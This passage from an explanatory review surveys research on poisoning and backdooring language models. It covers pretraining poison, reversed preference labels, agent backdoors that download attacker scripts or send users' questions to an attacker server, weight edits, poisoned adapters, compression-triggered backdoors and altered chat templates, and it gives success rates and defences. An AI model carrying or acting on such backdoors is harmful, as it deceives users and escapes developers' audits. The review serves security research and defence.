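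Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it is poisoning without a backdoor, as with the chatbot that promoted Corvane to every customer. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a question, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a reply favouring the attacker's brand than to one favouring the rival. They didn't count how often the model recommended the brand in replies it generated itself.

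Graf and colleagues repeated this test with three pairs of companies and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, this gap fell from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, still had a gap of 7.4 points. In these runs, fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. But Zhang and colleagues found a consistent shift in models several times larger, so size alone can't explain the difference in results. The two teams also fine-tuned on different data.

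Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### Share against number

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the two. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering every size, got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models in this half saw much more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

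The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and the team considers an increase of 50 noticeable degradation. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The results were about the same even though these shares differ more than twentyfold.

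| Training run | Total tokens | 0.1% of tokens | 0.001% of tokens | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600M | 12 billion | 12 million | 120,000 | 0.0035% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all sizes | 100 billion | 100 million | 1 million | 0.00042% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B | 260 billion | 260 million | 2.6 million | 0.00016% |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining stage | 5.9 trillion | 5.9 billion | 59 million | 0.000007% |

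As training sets grow, an attack becomes harder if it needs a fixed share of the training data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of documents, because there are more places to put them. No one has tested 250 documents in a run as large as the one in the last row.

This may be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Dilution therefore seems to have little effect, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, as with "Eastmere" in fine-tuning. The model learns what follows the trigger from the poisoned documents, and more clean text adds almost no counterexamples.

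The number of training steps that include poison may also matter. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned texts, not their share of the training data. However, the model needed more poisoned texts when they were concentrated in the same batches, the groups of texts that a model processes in one training step. When every text in a batch was poisoned, four steps were enough, but with 1,024 texts per batch, those steps used 4,096 poisoned texts. A real attacker's texts would probably be scattered across batches, so fewer would be needed.

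Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor and made its trigger more exact. Just after poisoning, similar but wrong triggers sometimes set off the payload, but this soon became rare again. Backdoors planted early in pretraining may therefore be harder to discover by accident, although they have more time to fade.

The same team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. According to the curves they fitted, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only three to five more poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves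 the weights, had a much larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

These runs seem to conflict with the forum post on phantom transfer, which reported that the share of poisoned data matters in fine-tuning. The difference may lie in the clean data. In the Llama runs, the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones were harmful questions with refusals, and the team always included equal numbers of the two. Only the number of harmless instructions grew a hundredfold, and these have little bearing on whether the model should refuse. The runs don't show what would happen if the number of refusals also grew a hundredfold.

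### How far the result reaches

Gibberish is an easy payload because the model only has to stop writing sensibly, and a language switch is not much harder. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for complex behaviour such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found more difficult. Souly and colleagues add that they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic later training. Their main pretraining experiment measured the backdoor before any such training.

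Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that one page would enter the corpus could make that page longer. Guaranteeing that a page enters the corpus is harder, so the estimates for Wikipedia and comment sections matter as much as the figure of 250.

For other kinds of damage, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects a model's predictions of clean text, with no trigger involved. If ε is the poisoning rate, they found that

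(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a,

where both perplexities are for the same clean text. The exponent a says how fast the damage grows. At a = 1, doubling the rate doubles the damage. A standard smooth model of training predicts a = 2, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified linear model in which a number q describes how often extreme values occur in the data. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) when each feature has only a few examples, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful. For q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so doubling the poisoning rate increases the damage by 41% when examples are scarce and by 100% when they are plentiful. Plentiful clean examples dilute the poison on every feature, whereas in sparse data a poisoned example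 can land on a feature with almost no clean examples to outweigh it.

A backdoor trigger looks like an extreme version of the sparse case, since clean text hardly ever contains it. This comparison goes beyond the paper, because the team did not measure backdoors and has not established the assumptions that link its results to real language models. But the comparison suggests how both findings could be true. The share of poisoned text could determine how much a model's general quality suffers, while the number of poisoned documents could determine whether it learns a particular trigger.

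### When the payload is a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the best test so far of a harder payload, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The models act as agents, meaning that a program runs the commands they write. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

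Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, with an ordinary trigger, any file path containing a certain company's name. They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the connection as a fact. Prose worked far better with the file-path trigger, where the largest model reached 92.7% after training on prose and 3.2% after training on conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a stated fact because it never corrects the fact. If so, Zhang and colleagues, who used only imitated conversations, may have underestimated what pretraining poison can do.

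The 92.7% figure needs careful interpretation because the team drew 32 samples for each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the payload. The table gives the prose results after all training stages, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | File path: any of 32 | File path: per sample | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
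| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 figure is relevant to an attacker who gets many chances. The per-sample figure is closer to the attack success rate in other studies, and by that measure the largest model wrote the command about half the time. The payload also appeared unevenly across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per sample, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 samples, but 10.5% did.

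Clean models never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples on prompts without the trigger. Those control prompts were routine shell tasks. Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests because they might act as triggers by themselves, but the file-path prompts were setup requests. The controls therefore don't measure how often poisoned models would write the command when a setup request names a different company, and some of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request rather than the path.

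Success rose with model size for both triggers, whereas Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may be better at keeping a complicated backdoor through later training without being better at learning a simple one. Every model was trained on the same poison in the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether success depends on the share of text that is poisoned or the number of poisoned documents. The trend also comes from only three model sizes, and individual runs varied widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the any-of-32 rate for file paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

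In another run, Hu and colleagues cut the poison for the largest model to 0.0005% of tokens (about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents) and used the rare string as the trigger. After all the later training, the model produced the command at least once in 32 samples for 1.4% of prompts. For a rough comparison, Souly and colleagues made models of every size write gibberish with 250 documents containing slightly fewer tokens in total, but they measured that result straight after pretraining.

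## Planting a backdoor through preference data and reinforcement learning

Someone who only rates replies can also plant a backdoor. If a dishonest rater labels the worse of two replies as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger, preference training pushes the model towards worse replies when the trigger is present. This attack is less direct than contributing conversations for the model to imitate, because the rater doesn't choose the words the finished model writes.

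### Reversing the preferred reply

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that gives a reply x to a prompt p a score r(p, x). If the rater preferred x⁺ to x⁻, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r(p, x⁺) − r(p, x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. Suppose honest raters always pick the safer reply, and 5% of the pairs contain a trigger and a reversed label. A reward model that ignores the trigger achieves its lowest average loss, 0.199, by assigning the safer reply a probability of 0.95. A reward model that assigns the less safe reply a probability near 1 when the trigger appears, and a probability near 0 otherwise, can bring the loss close to zero.

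In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this on about 42,500 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the more harmless reply. They added the word "SUDO" to some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. The table shows how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model still gave the safer reply the higher score.

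| Poisoning rate | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Even the clean reward model agrees with the raters only 73% of the time, partly because raters often disagree with one another. A complete reversal of its preferences would therefore give about 27% agreement, which is the figure in the last row. A larger reward model was no more resistant, and six other trigger strings gave similar results.

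### Where the error weakens

Users never see the reward model's scores. In the next stage, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chat model. Leaving out a term that preserves general ability, PPO maximises

E[r(p, x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the chat model, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and KL measures how far the two have moved apart. Here the attack needed far more poison. Rando and Tramèr found that the chat model gave harmful replies to triggered prompts only when the poisoning rate reached about 5%, ten times the rate that had already misled the reward model.

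The objective explains part of this gap. At its exact optimum, the odds of a harmful reply over a safe one are the starting odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the harmful reply's advantage in score. If the starting model writes a harmful reply 1% of the time, an advantage of 2β raises this to 7%, and an advantage of 5β raises it to 60%. The accuracies in the table record only which reply scored higher, but the chat model's behavior depends more on the size of the harmful reply's advantage, which grew with the poisoning rate.

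PPO can reinforce only replies that the chat model writes during training. A higher poisoning rate puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the model more chances to write a harmful reply and receive a high score. This assumes that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for PPO. If the developer uses new prompts, the trigger might never appear during training.

A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when PPO ran for two passes instead of one, or when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, though the backdoor trained on murder prompts seldom worked on other topics. Rando and Tramèr also found that fine-tuning alone, on data with the same poison, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new harmful requests. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a backdoor harder to plant but more general. Later fine-tuning attacks did work on new requests, so the claim about generality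 has not held up.

### A competition to find the triggers

In 2024 the same researchers and colleagues ran a competition, described in Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), *Competition Report*. They planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 chat models. For each model, they asked teams to find a string that made its replies as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The five models' scores summed to 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

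The best of twelve submissions reached −33.4, or 91% of the way from the first score to the second. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Both teams looked for tokens whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them, differed unusually between the five models. A defender with only one suspect model can't make this comparison. The third team, which didn't use it, got 65% of the way.

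The organisers had also made the task easier than a real search. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, and a month before the deadline they revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Even so, teams could succeed without finding the trigger. For one model, the winning team's string produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger did, though the two shared no tokens. A defender who found such a string would have a working jailbreak but wouldn't know the attacker's trigger.

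### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β log[π(x⁺|p)/π₀(x⁺|p)] − β log[π(x⁻|p)/π₀(x⁻|p)]).

DPO removes the step at which the attack on PPO weakened. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that attacking DPO took much less poisoned data, provided the attacker chose the pairs well. They trained a clean model, then swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the pairs where it most strongly favoured the preferred one. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered replies from 1 to 5. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs gave a rating of 3.42 with this selection method and 2.26 with random selection, which needed 4% to reach 3.43. An outside rater would struggle to select the most useful pairs, because those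 for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the two other models tested.

The payload can also be a name. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, made models mention a chosen entity in a favourable or unfavourable way by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the dataset. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, then compared 22 models, using DPO with 3% of the pairs poisoned and "What do you think?" as the trigger. They counted how much more often each model mentioned the attacker's chosen subject than its clean version did. Three of the models show how widely the results varied, in percentage points:

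| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

Size did not explain the differences, as larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The choice of trigger made a large difference. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the increase was 5.6 points with "What do you think?" and 96.6 with "SUDO". Fu and colleagues also report that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoning rate, but this relationship poorly predicts how much poison an attacker needs. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it gives a mention rate of about 6% at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the main experiment measured about 65%, and an impossible mention rate of more than 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

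A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely write the payload. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, and two models learned to favour the poisoned reply in about 99% of those training pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for one model and 7% for the other. The loss function may explain this gap, because it depends only on how the two replies' probabilities change relative to each other. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the rejected reply much less probable while the poisoned one stays improbable.

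More natural triggers are possible, but their effect is harder to isolate. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an angry tone combined with a violent request as the trigger. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 71.7% of violent requests with angry wording it had not seen in training, and to 23.7% of normal inputs. But a model poisoned with the trigger "SUDO" instead also gave harmful replies to 47.8% of the same angry requests. Compared with that model, training on angry triggers raised the rate by about 24 percentage points, half the 48-point gap between angry requests and normal inputs.

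*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a minimum number of label reversals for attacking a simplified version of DPO, in which the log-odds between two replies are a linear function of fixed features. In this setting, reversing one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, whatever the model's current weights. To make training settle on chosen weights θ†, the attacker has to cancel the clean gradient g† at those weights, which takes at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds a defence on the same property by removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would shift the gradient most. Neither result is specific to attacks that use triggers.

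Preference labels can come from ordinary users as well as paid raters, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines poisoning through users' feedback. With 10% of 2,000 DPO pairs poisoned, the planted content appeared in only about 5% of open-ended replies. This attack aims to change replies for every user, but a rater could also plant a backdoor by poisoning feedback.

### Poison in two stages

Most of these experiments tested the effect of poisoning the preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of clean and poisoned fine-tuning and preference training. It used four chat models with up to eight billion parameters and an ordinary sentence as the trigger. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning set (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference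 training with either DPO or PPO then brought that rate close to zero.

Poisoning only the reward model also had almost no effect, even at 5%. Poisoning both fine-tuning and the reward model worked on every model except the smallest. This casts some doubt on the 5% threshold from 2023, because Rando and Tramèr had also left poisoned examples in their fine-tuning data. They say the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but the newer experiment suggests that poisoning the reward model may work only if the chat model already writes some harmful replies.

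With DPO, poisoning preference pairs alone could succeed, and adding a little fine-tuning poison helped:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and last rows as equal poisoning budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. 0.5% of the refusal examples is about 23 conversations, while 0.5% of the preference pairs is roughly 200. Splitting the poison between the two datasets therefore gave a better result with fewer poisoned examples in total.

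The team concludes that clean preference training only deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor, but the two-stage results don't establish this. The poisoned preference training began while the backdoor was still working and may have preserved it. Clean preference training seems to have removed most of the backdoor, at least in a three-stage experiment that tests this better. The backdoor did not return when clean DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model.

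### When clean reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) reported the opposite effect in agents. The researchers added fine-tuning examples in which the assistant sends the user's question to an attacker's server and uses the answer that comes back. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 0% to 0.2% of replies. After reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest reward, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs of the kind used in training and to between 13% and 30% on held-out ones.

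The planted behaviour spread because it earned more reward. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several replies to each question and gives reply i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable. If the only correct reply out of four is the one that used the server, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero, so the server's help matters only on questions that the model often gets wrong. In one run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of replies that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer watching only the accuracy would have thought that training was going well.

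The attacker's server was also nearly ideal, because the team had loaded it with the correct answer to every training and test question. The planted behaviour still had to be strong enough before reinforcement learning began. When Lai and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned with a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the same 600 steps did not amplify it.

Those headline rates come mostly from a version without a trigger, in which the model could contact the server on any question. In a second version, the trigger was a standard instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's rate of contacting the server on held-out prompts with the trigger from about 1% to 30%, and the model never contacted the server without the trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it. Such a trigger has to be common in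 the reinforcement learning data, or the model gets too few chances to earn the extra reward.

The server could also change what Qwen3-8B wrote in ordinary replies. With each correct answer, it sent a recommendation for the 3D printer brand Bambu Lab and an instruction to copy the recommendation. Training rewarded the whole reply, including the copied advertisement. On 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of Creality, which the model had recommended most often before, fell from 64% to 21%. The preference remained even when the model did not contact the server. When the server sent insecure code instead of the advertisement, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72% among replies written without the server. The share stayed at 2% in a model trained without the poisoned examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the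 advertisement but still sent users' questions to the server.

Automated auditors did badly at finding the server calls in training transcripts. With its best prompt, a Claude Haiku auditor flagged 22 replies in a 1% sample, and only one was a real case, a precision of 4.5%. With a single hit, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 23%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 replies, none of which contacted the server. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the server calls. Logging the outside addresses a model contacts during training should make that easier.

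The amplification and the lasting brand preference were both found in agents with tools. A plain chat model can't contact a server for correct answers, so it can't gain reward in this way. But reinforcement learning should still strengthen whatever earns more reward than the model's other replies. This also fits the plain-chat results of Sanderson and colleagues, where clean preference training penalised the payload, which was compliance with harmful requests. A recommendation for Corvane in Eastmere lies between these two cases. If the reward model scores all printer brands equally, clean training shouldn't directly strengthen or remove the backdoor. If it gives higher scores to confident, specific recommendations, training might strengthen the backdoor. No one has yet tested this in plain chat.

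An attacker can plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning without tools by contributing some of the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, without changing the program that checks the answers.

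## Backdoors placed in published model files

An attacker can download a clean open model, add a backdoor and upload the result, without having to get poisoned examples into anyone else's training data. Everyone who uses that file gets the backdoor, but the attacker has to persuade people to download it. Besides the weights, the attacker can change other parts that a published model can include, such as a chat template, a compressed copy of the weights or a small add-on.

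### Editing the weights directly

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, calculated a change to a model's weights instead of training the backdoor in. They treated the feed-forward part of each layer as a memory. A word and its context produce a vector k, the key, and a weight matrix W turns it into a value Wk, which influences what the model writes next. The attacker wants a change Δ that gives keys containing the trigger a new value and leaves the values of ordinary keys alone. For one triggered key k and a desired change r, the simplest version minimises

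‖Δk − r‖² + Σ_ordinary ‖Δk_j‖².

The first term measures how far the edit falls short on the trigger, and the second measures the disturbance to ordinary text. Suppose k has length 1, and λ measures how heavily ordinary text uses the direction of k. If that direction is independent of the others, the best edit achieves 1/(1 + λ) of the desired change, which is 91% at λ = 0.1 and 10% at λ = 9. A rare word is therefore an easier trigger than a common one, because ordinary text hardly uses the rare word's direction.

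The full method edits several layers, using 15 examples with the trigger and their 15 clean originals. For GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, it took 380 seconds and changed about 3% of the weights. In the test closest to chat, the payload was a negative opinion on whatever topic the prompt raised. The edited model produced it on 96.9% of triggered prompts and the clean model on 6.7%. After further training on clean instructions, the rates were 84.4% and 4.4%.

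A user would see an ordinary model file with almost unchanged scores. On a set of conversational questions, GPT-J gave exactly correct answers 55.6% of the time before the backdoor edit and 55.5% after it. Training a similar backdoor into the model with 67,349 examples, half of them poisoned, lowered that score to 40.2%. GPT-J's accuracy at judging whether a review was favourable stayed at 64% after the edit, but this is weaker evidence that the edit preserves the model's ability, because guessing would have scored about 50%. The result with a few worked examples in the prompt is more convincing, because accuracy fell by only 0.1 points from 92.7%.

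GPT-J is an old model without chat training, but in November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a smaller edit on a capable agent. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons is enough to insert a short payload. The technique, named Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). A short fixed command is a simpler payload than a slanted opinion on any topic, so Lazarus doesn't show that editing ten neurons could control longer text. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot the anomalous weights.

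An attacker can add a backdoor without changing a model's weights. Some file formats store the model's computational graph, the list of operations that turn its input into its output, and the attacker can change those operations instead. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used this method to add a backdoor that removes the model's restrictions.

### Adapters that users add to a trusted model

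Many people who would never download a whole model from a stranger will try a stranger's adapter. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user combines with a base model, for instance to make it better at coding or at playing a fictional character. The usual kind, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. The user sees a base model from a reputable developer and an adapter that does improve the advertised skill.

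In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) backdoored a coding adapter for that model. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its replies to questions about OpenAI, compared with none with the clean adapter. Another made it reply negatively to questions about Joe Biden, lowering a positivity score from 73 to 30 out of 100. The poisoned examples amounted to only 1% to 2% of the adapter's ordinary training data. The two backdoored adapters scored 0.194 and 0.220 on coding, compared with 0.198 for the clean adapter and 0.174 without any adapter, so someone choosing adapters by their scores would have had no reason to avoid either.

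To avoid the work of backdooring each adapter separately, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, trained an adapter on the backdoor alone. They then merged it by simple arithmetic with adapters that other people had made for useful tasks. Merging needs no further training, so an attacker could republish many popular adapters with the same backdoor. The attack worked best when the backdoor sat mainly in the feed-forward weights, which BadEdit also changes. In one test, deleting the adapter's feed-forward part cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero.

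The table shows results for the merging method the team recommends, averaged over three payloads: insulting or negative replies, refusals, and compliance with harmful requests.

| Base model and task | Score, clean adapter | Score, merged adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
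| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B, coding | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

The side effects were small for common sense and medicine, but the coding adapters lost more than a fifth of their score, which a programmer might well notice. Some adapters also did worse than the averages suggest. The common-sense score fell to about 75% for Llama adapters that change only the query and key weights in attention, but stayed at about 87% for those that change the query and value weights. The two base models had different kinds of trigger, so the table can't show which model is easier to attack.

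In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found somewhat lower success rates with adapters trained on mathematical word problems. With 5% of the training data poisoned, five backdoors made three chat models comply with 69% to 83% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Neither team's main results include the rate for a clean adapter on the same triggered inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the backdoors may have caused only part of the compliance.

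### Backdoors that wait for compression

Developers usually release weights at full precision, but users often run a compressed copy that needs less memory. Compression, also called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same compressed model.

A malicious publisher can use this rounding to hide a backdoor. Suppose one set of weights makes the model recommend Corvane to customers in Eastmere. The publisher can look for a second set that behaves normally but rounds to the same values, and publish that instead. The retailer tests the full-precision model, finds nothing wrong, and then activates the backdoor by compressing the model to save memory. The publisher has to guess how users will compress the model, and a different rounding method might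 not activate the backdoor. Coarser rounding gives the publisher more sets of weights to choose from, because each weight can move further without changing its rounded value.

Compression affects how the model runs, not what the user writes, so it isn't a trigger in the sense used so far. But it can switch on a backdoor that still needs a word or topic to produce its payload. Researchers have tested a similar combination, with compilation in place of compression. Compilation is another routine step, which reorganises a model's calculations to make them faster. They built models in which a trigger did nothing until someone compiled the model. Across four open models and four tasks, their attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They measured changed predictions, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attacks would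 work on longer text.

Defenders therefore need to test the exact file that will run, with the same software settings, and not just the original release. Users often download files that someone else has already compressed. In that case, the publisher doesn't need the rounding trick and can compress a backdoored model and label it as a copy of a well-known one.

### Altered chat templates

The simplest of these attacks doesn't change the model's weights. It alters the chat template, a small program that GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template puts a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text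 as the original template.

The hidden rule is therefore in the file's template and not in the network, which is only following instructions. The rule is more exact than a learned backdoor. In the multi-trigger experiments on fine-tuning, "James" alone often set off a backdoor meant for "James Bond", whereas a template that checks for the full phrase does nothing when only half of it appears.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models of up to 72 billion parameters with clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. For one payload, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a user wrote "please answer precisely". When the altered template and the trigger were both present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. With only one of them, it changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent; for example,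 when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

A second payload was a web address chosen by the attacker. On triggered questions, models included the address visibly in about 90% of replies, hidden in the formatting code in 81%, and in encoded form in 67%. It never appeared without both the trigger and the altered template. These results need no correction for a base rate because a clean model would not be expected to write that address.

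Models that followed instructions more faithfully also tended to be easier to attack this way. A causal link is plausible because the attack relies on the model obeying the system prompt, but Fogel and colleagues did not establish one. If the link exists, making models better at following instructions won't help against altered templates.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these files to Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, and its security scans did not flag them. The scans check for malware and unsafe file formats, but the altered template is plain text with ordinary programming logic. The team later removed the files and reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

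Template tampering should still be the easiest of these attacks to catch, because anyone can read a template. A user can compare it with the one in the developer's original release, or load the weights with the official template, which removes this backdoor completely. Comparison raises false alarms, since many organisations customise templates for good reasons, and an attacker can disguise the added lines from a scanner that looks for known patterns. But in April 2026, Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a platform could have people review all of them and then check only new ones.

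### Real cases

The researchers in these experiments planted the backdoors themselves to show what was possible, and none of the experiments documents a malicious backdoor in a widely used chat model. In one public demonstration, the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* introduced BadSeek, an open coding model that its maker trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote, and let readers try it.

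Attackers have also put conventional malware in model files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious pickle files found on public platforms. Pickle files can run code as soon as someone loads them, so the malware works even if the model never generates any text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise distinguishes malware hidden in model files from behaviour hidden in weights. A safer file format stops code from running when the file loads, but has no effect on a backdoor in the weights.

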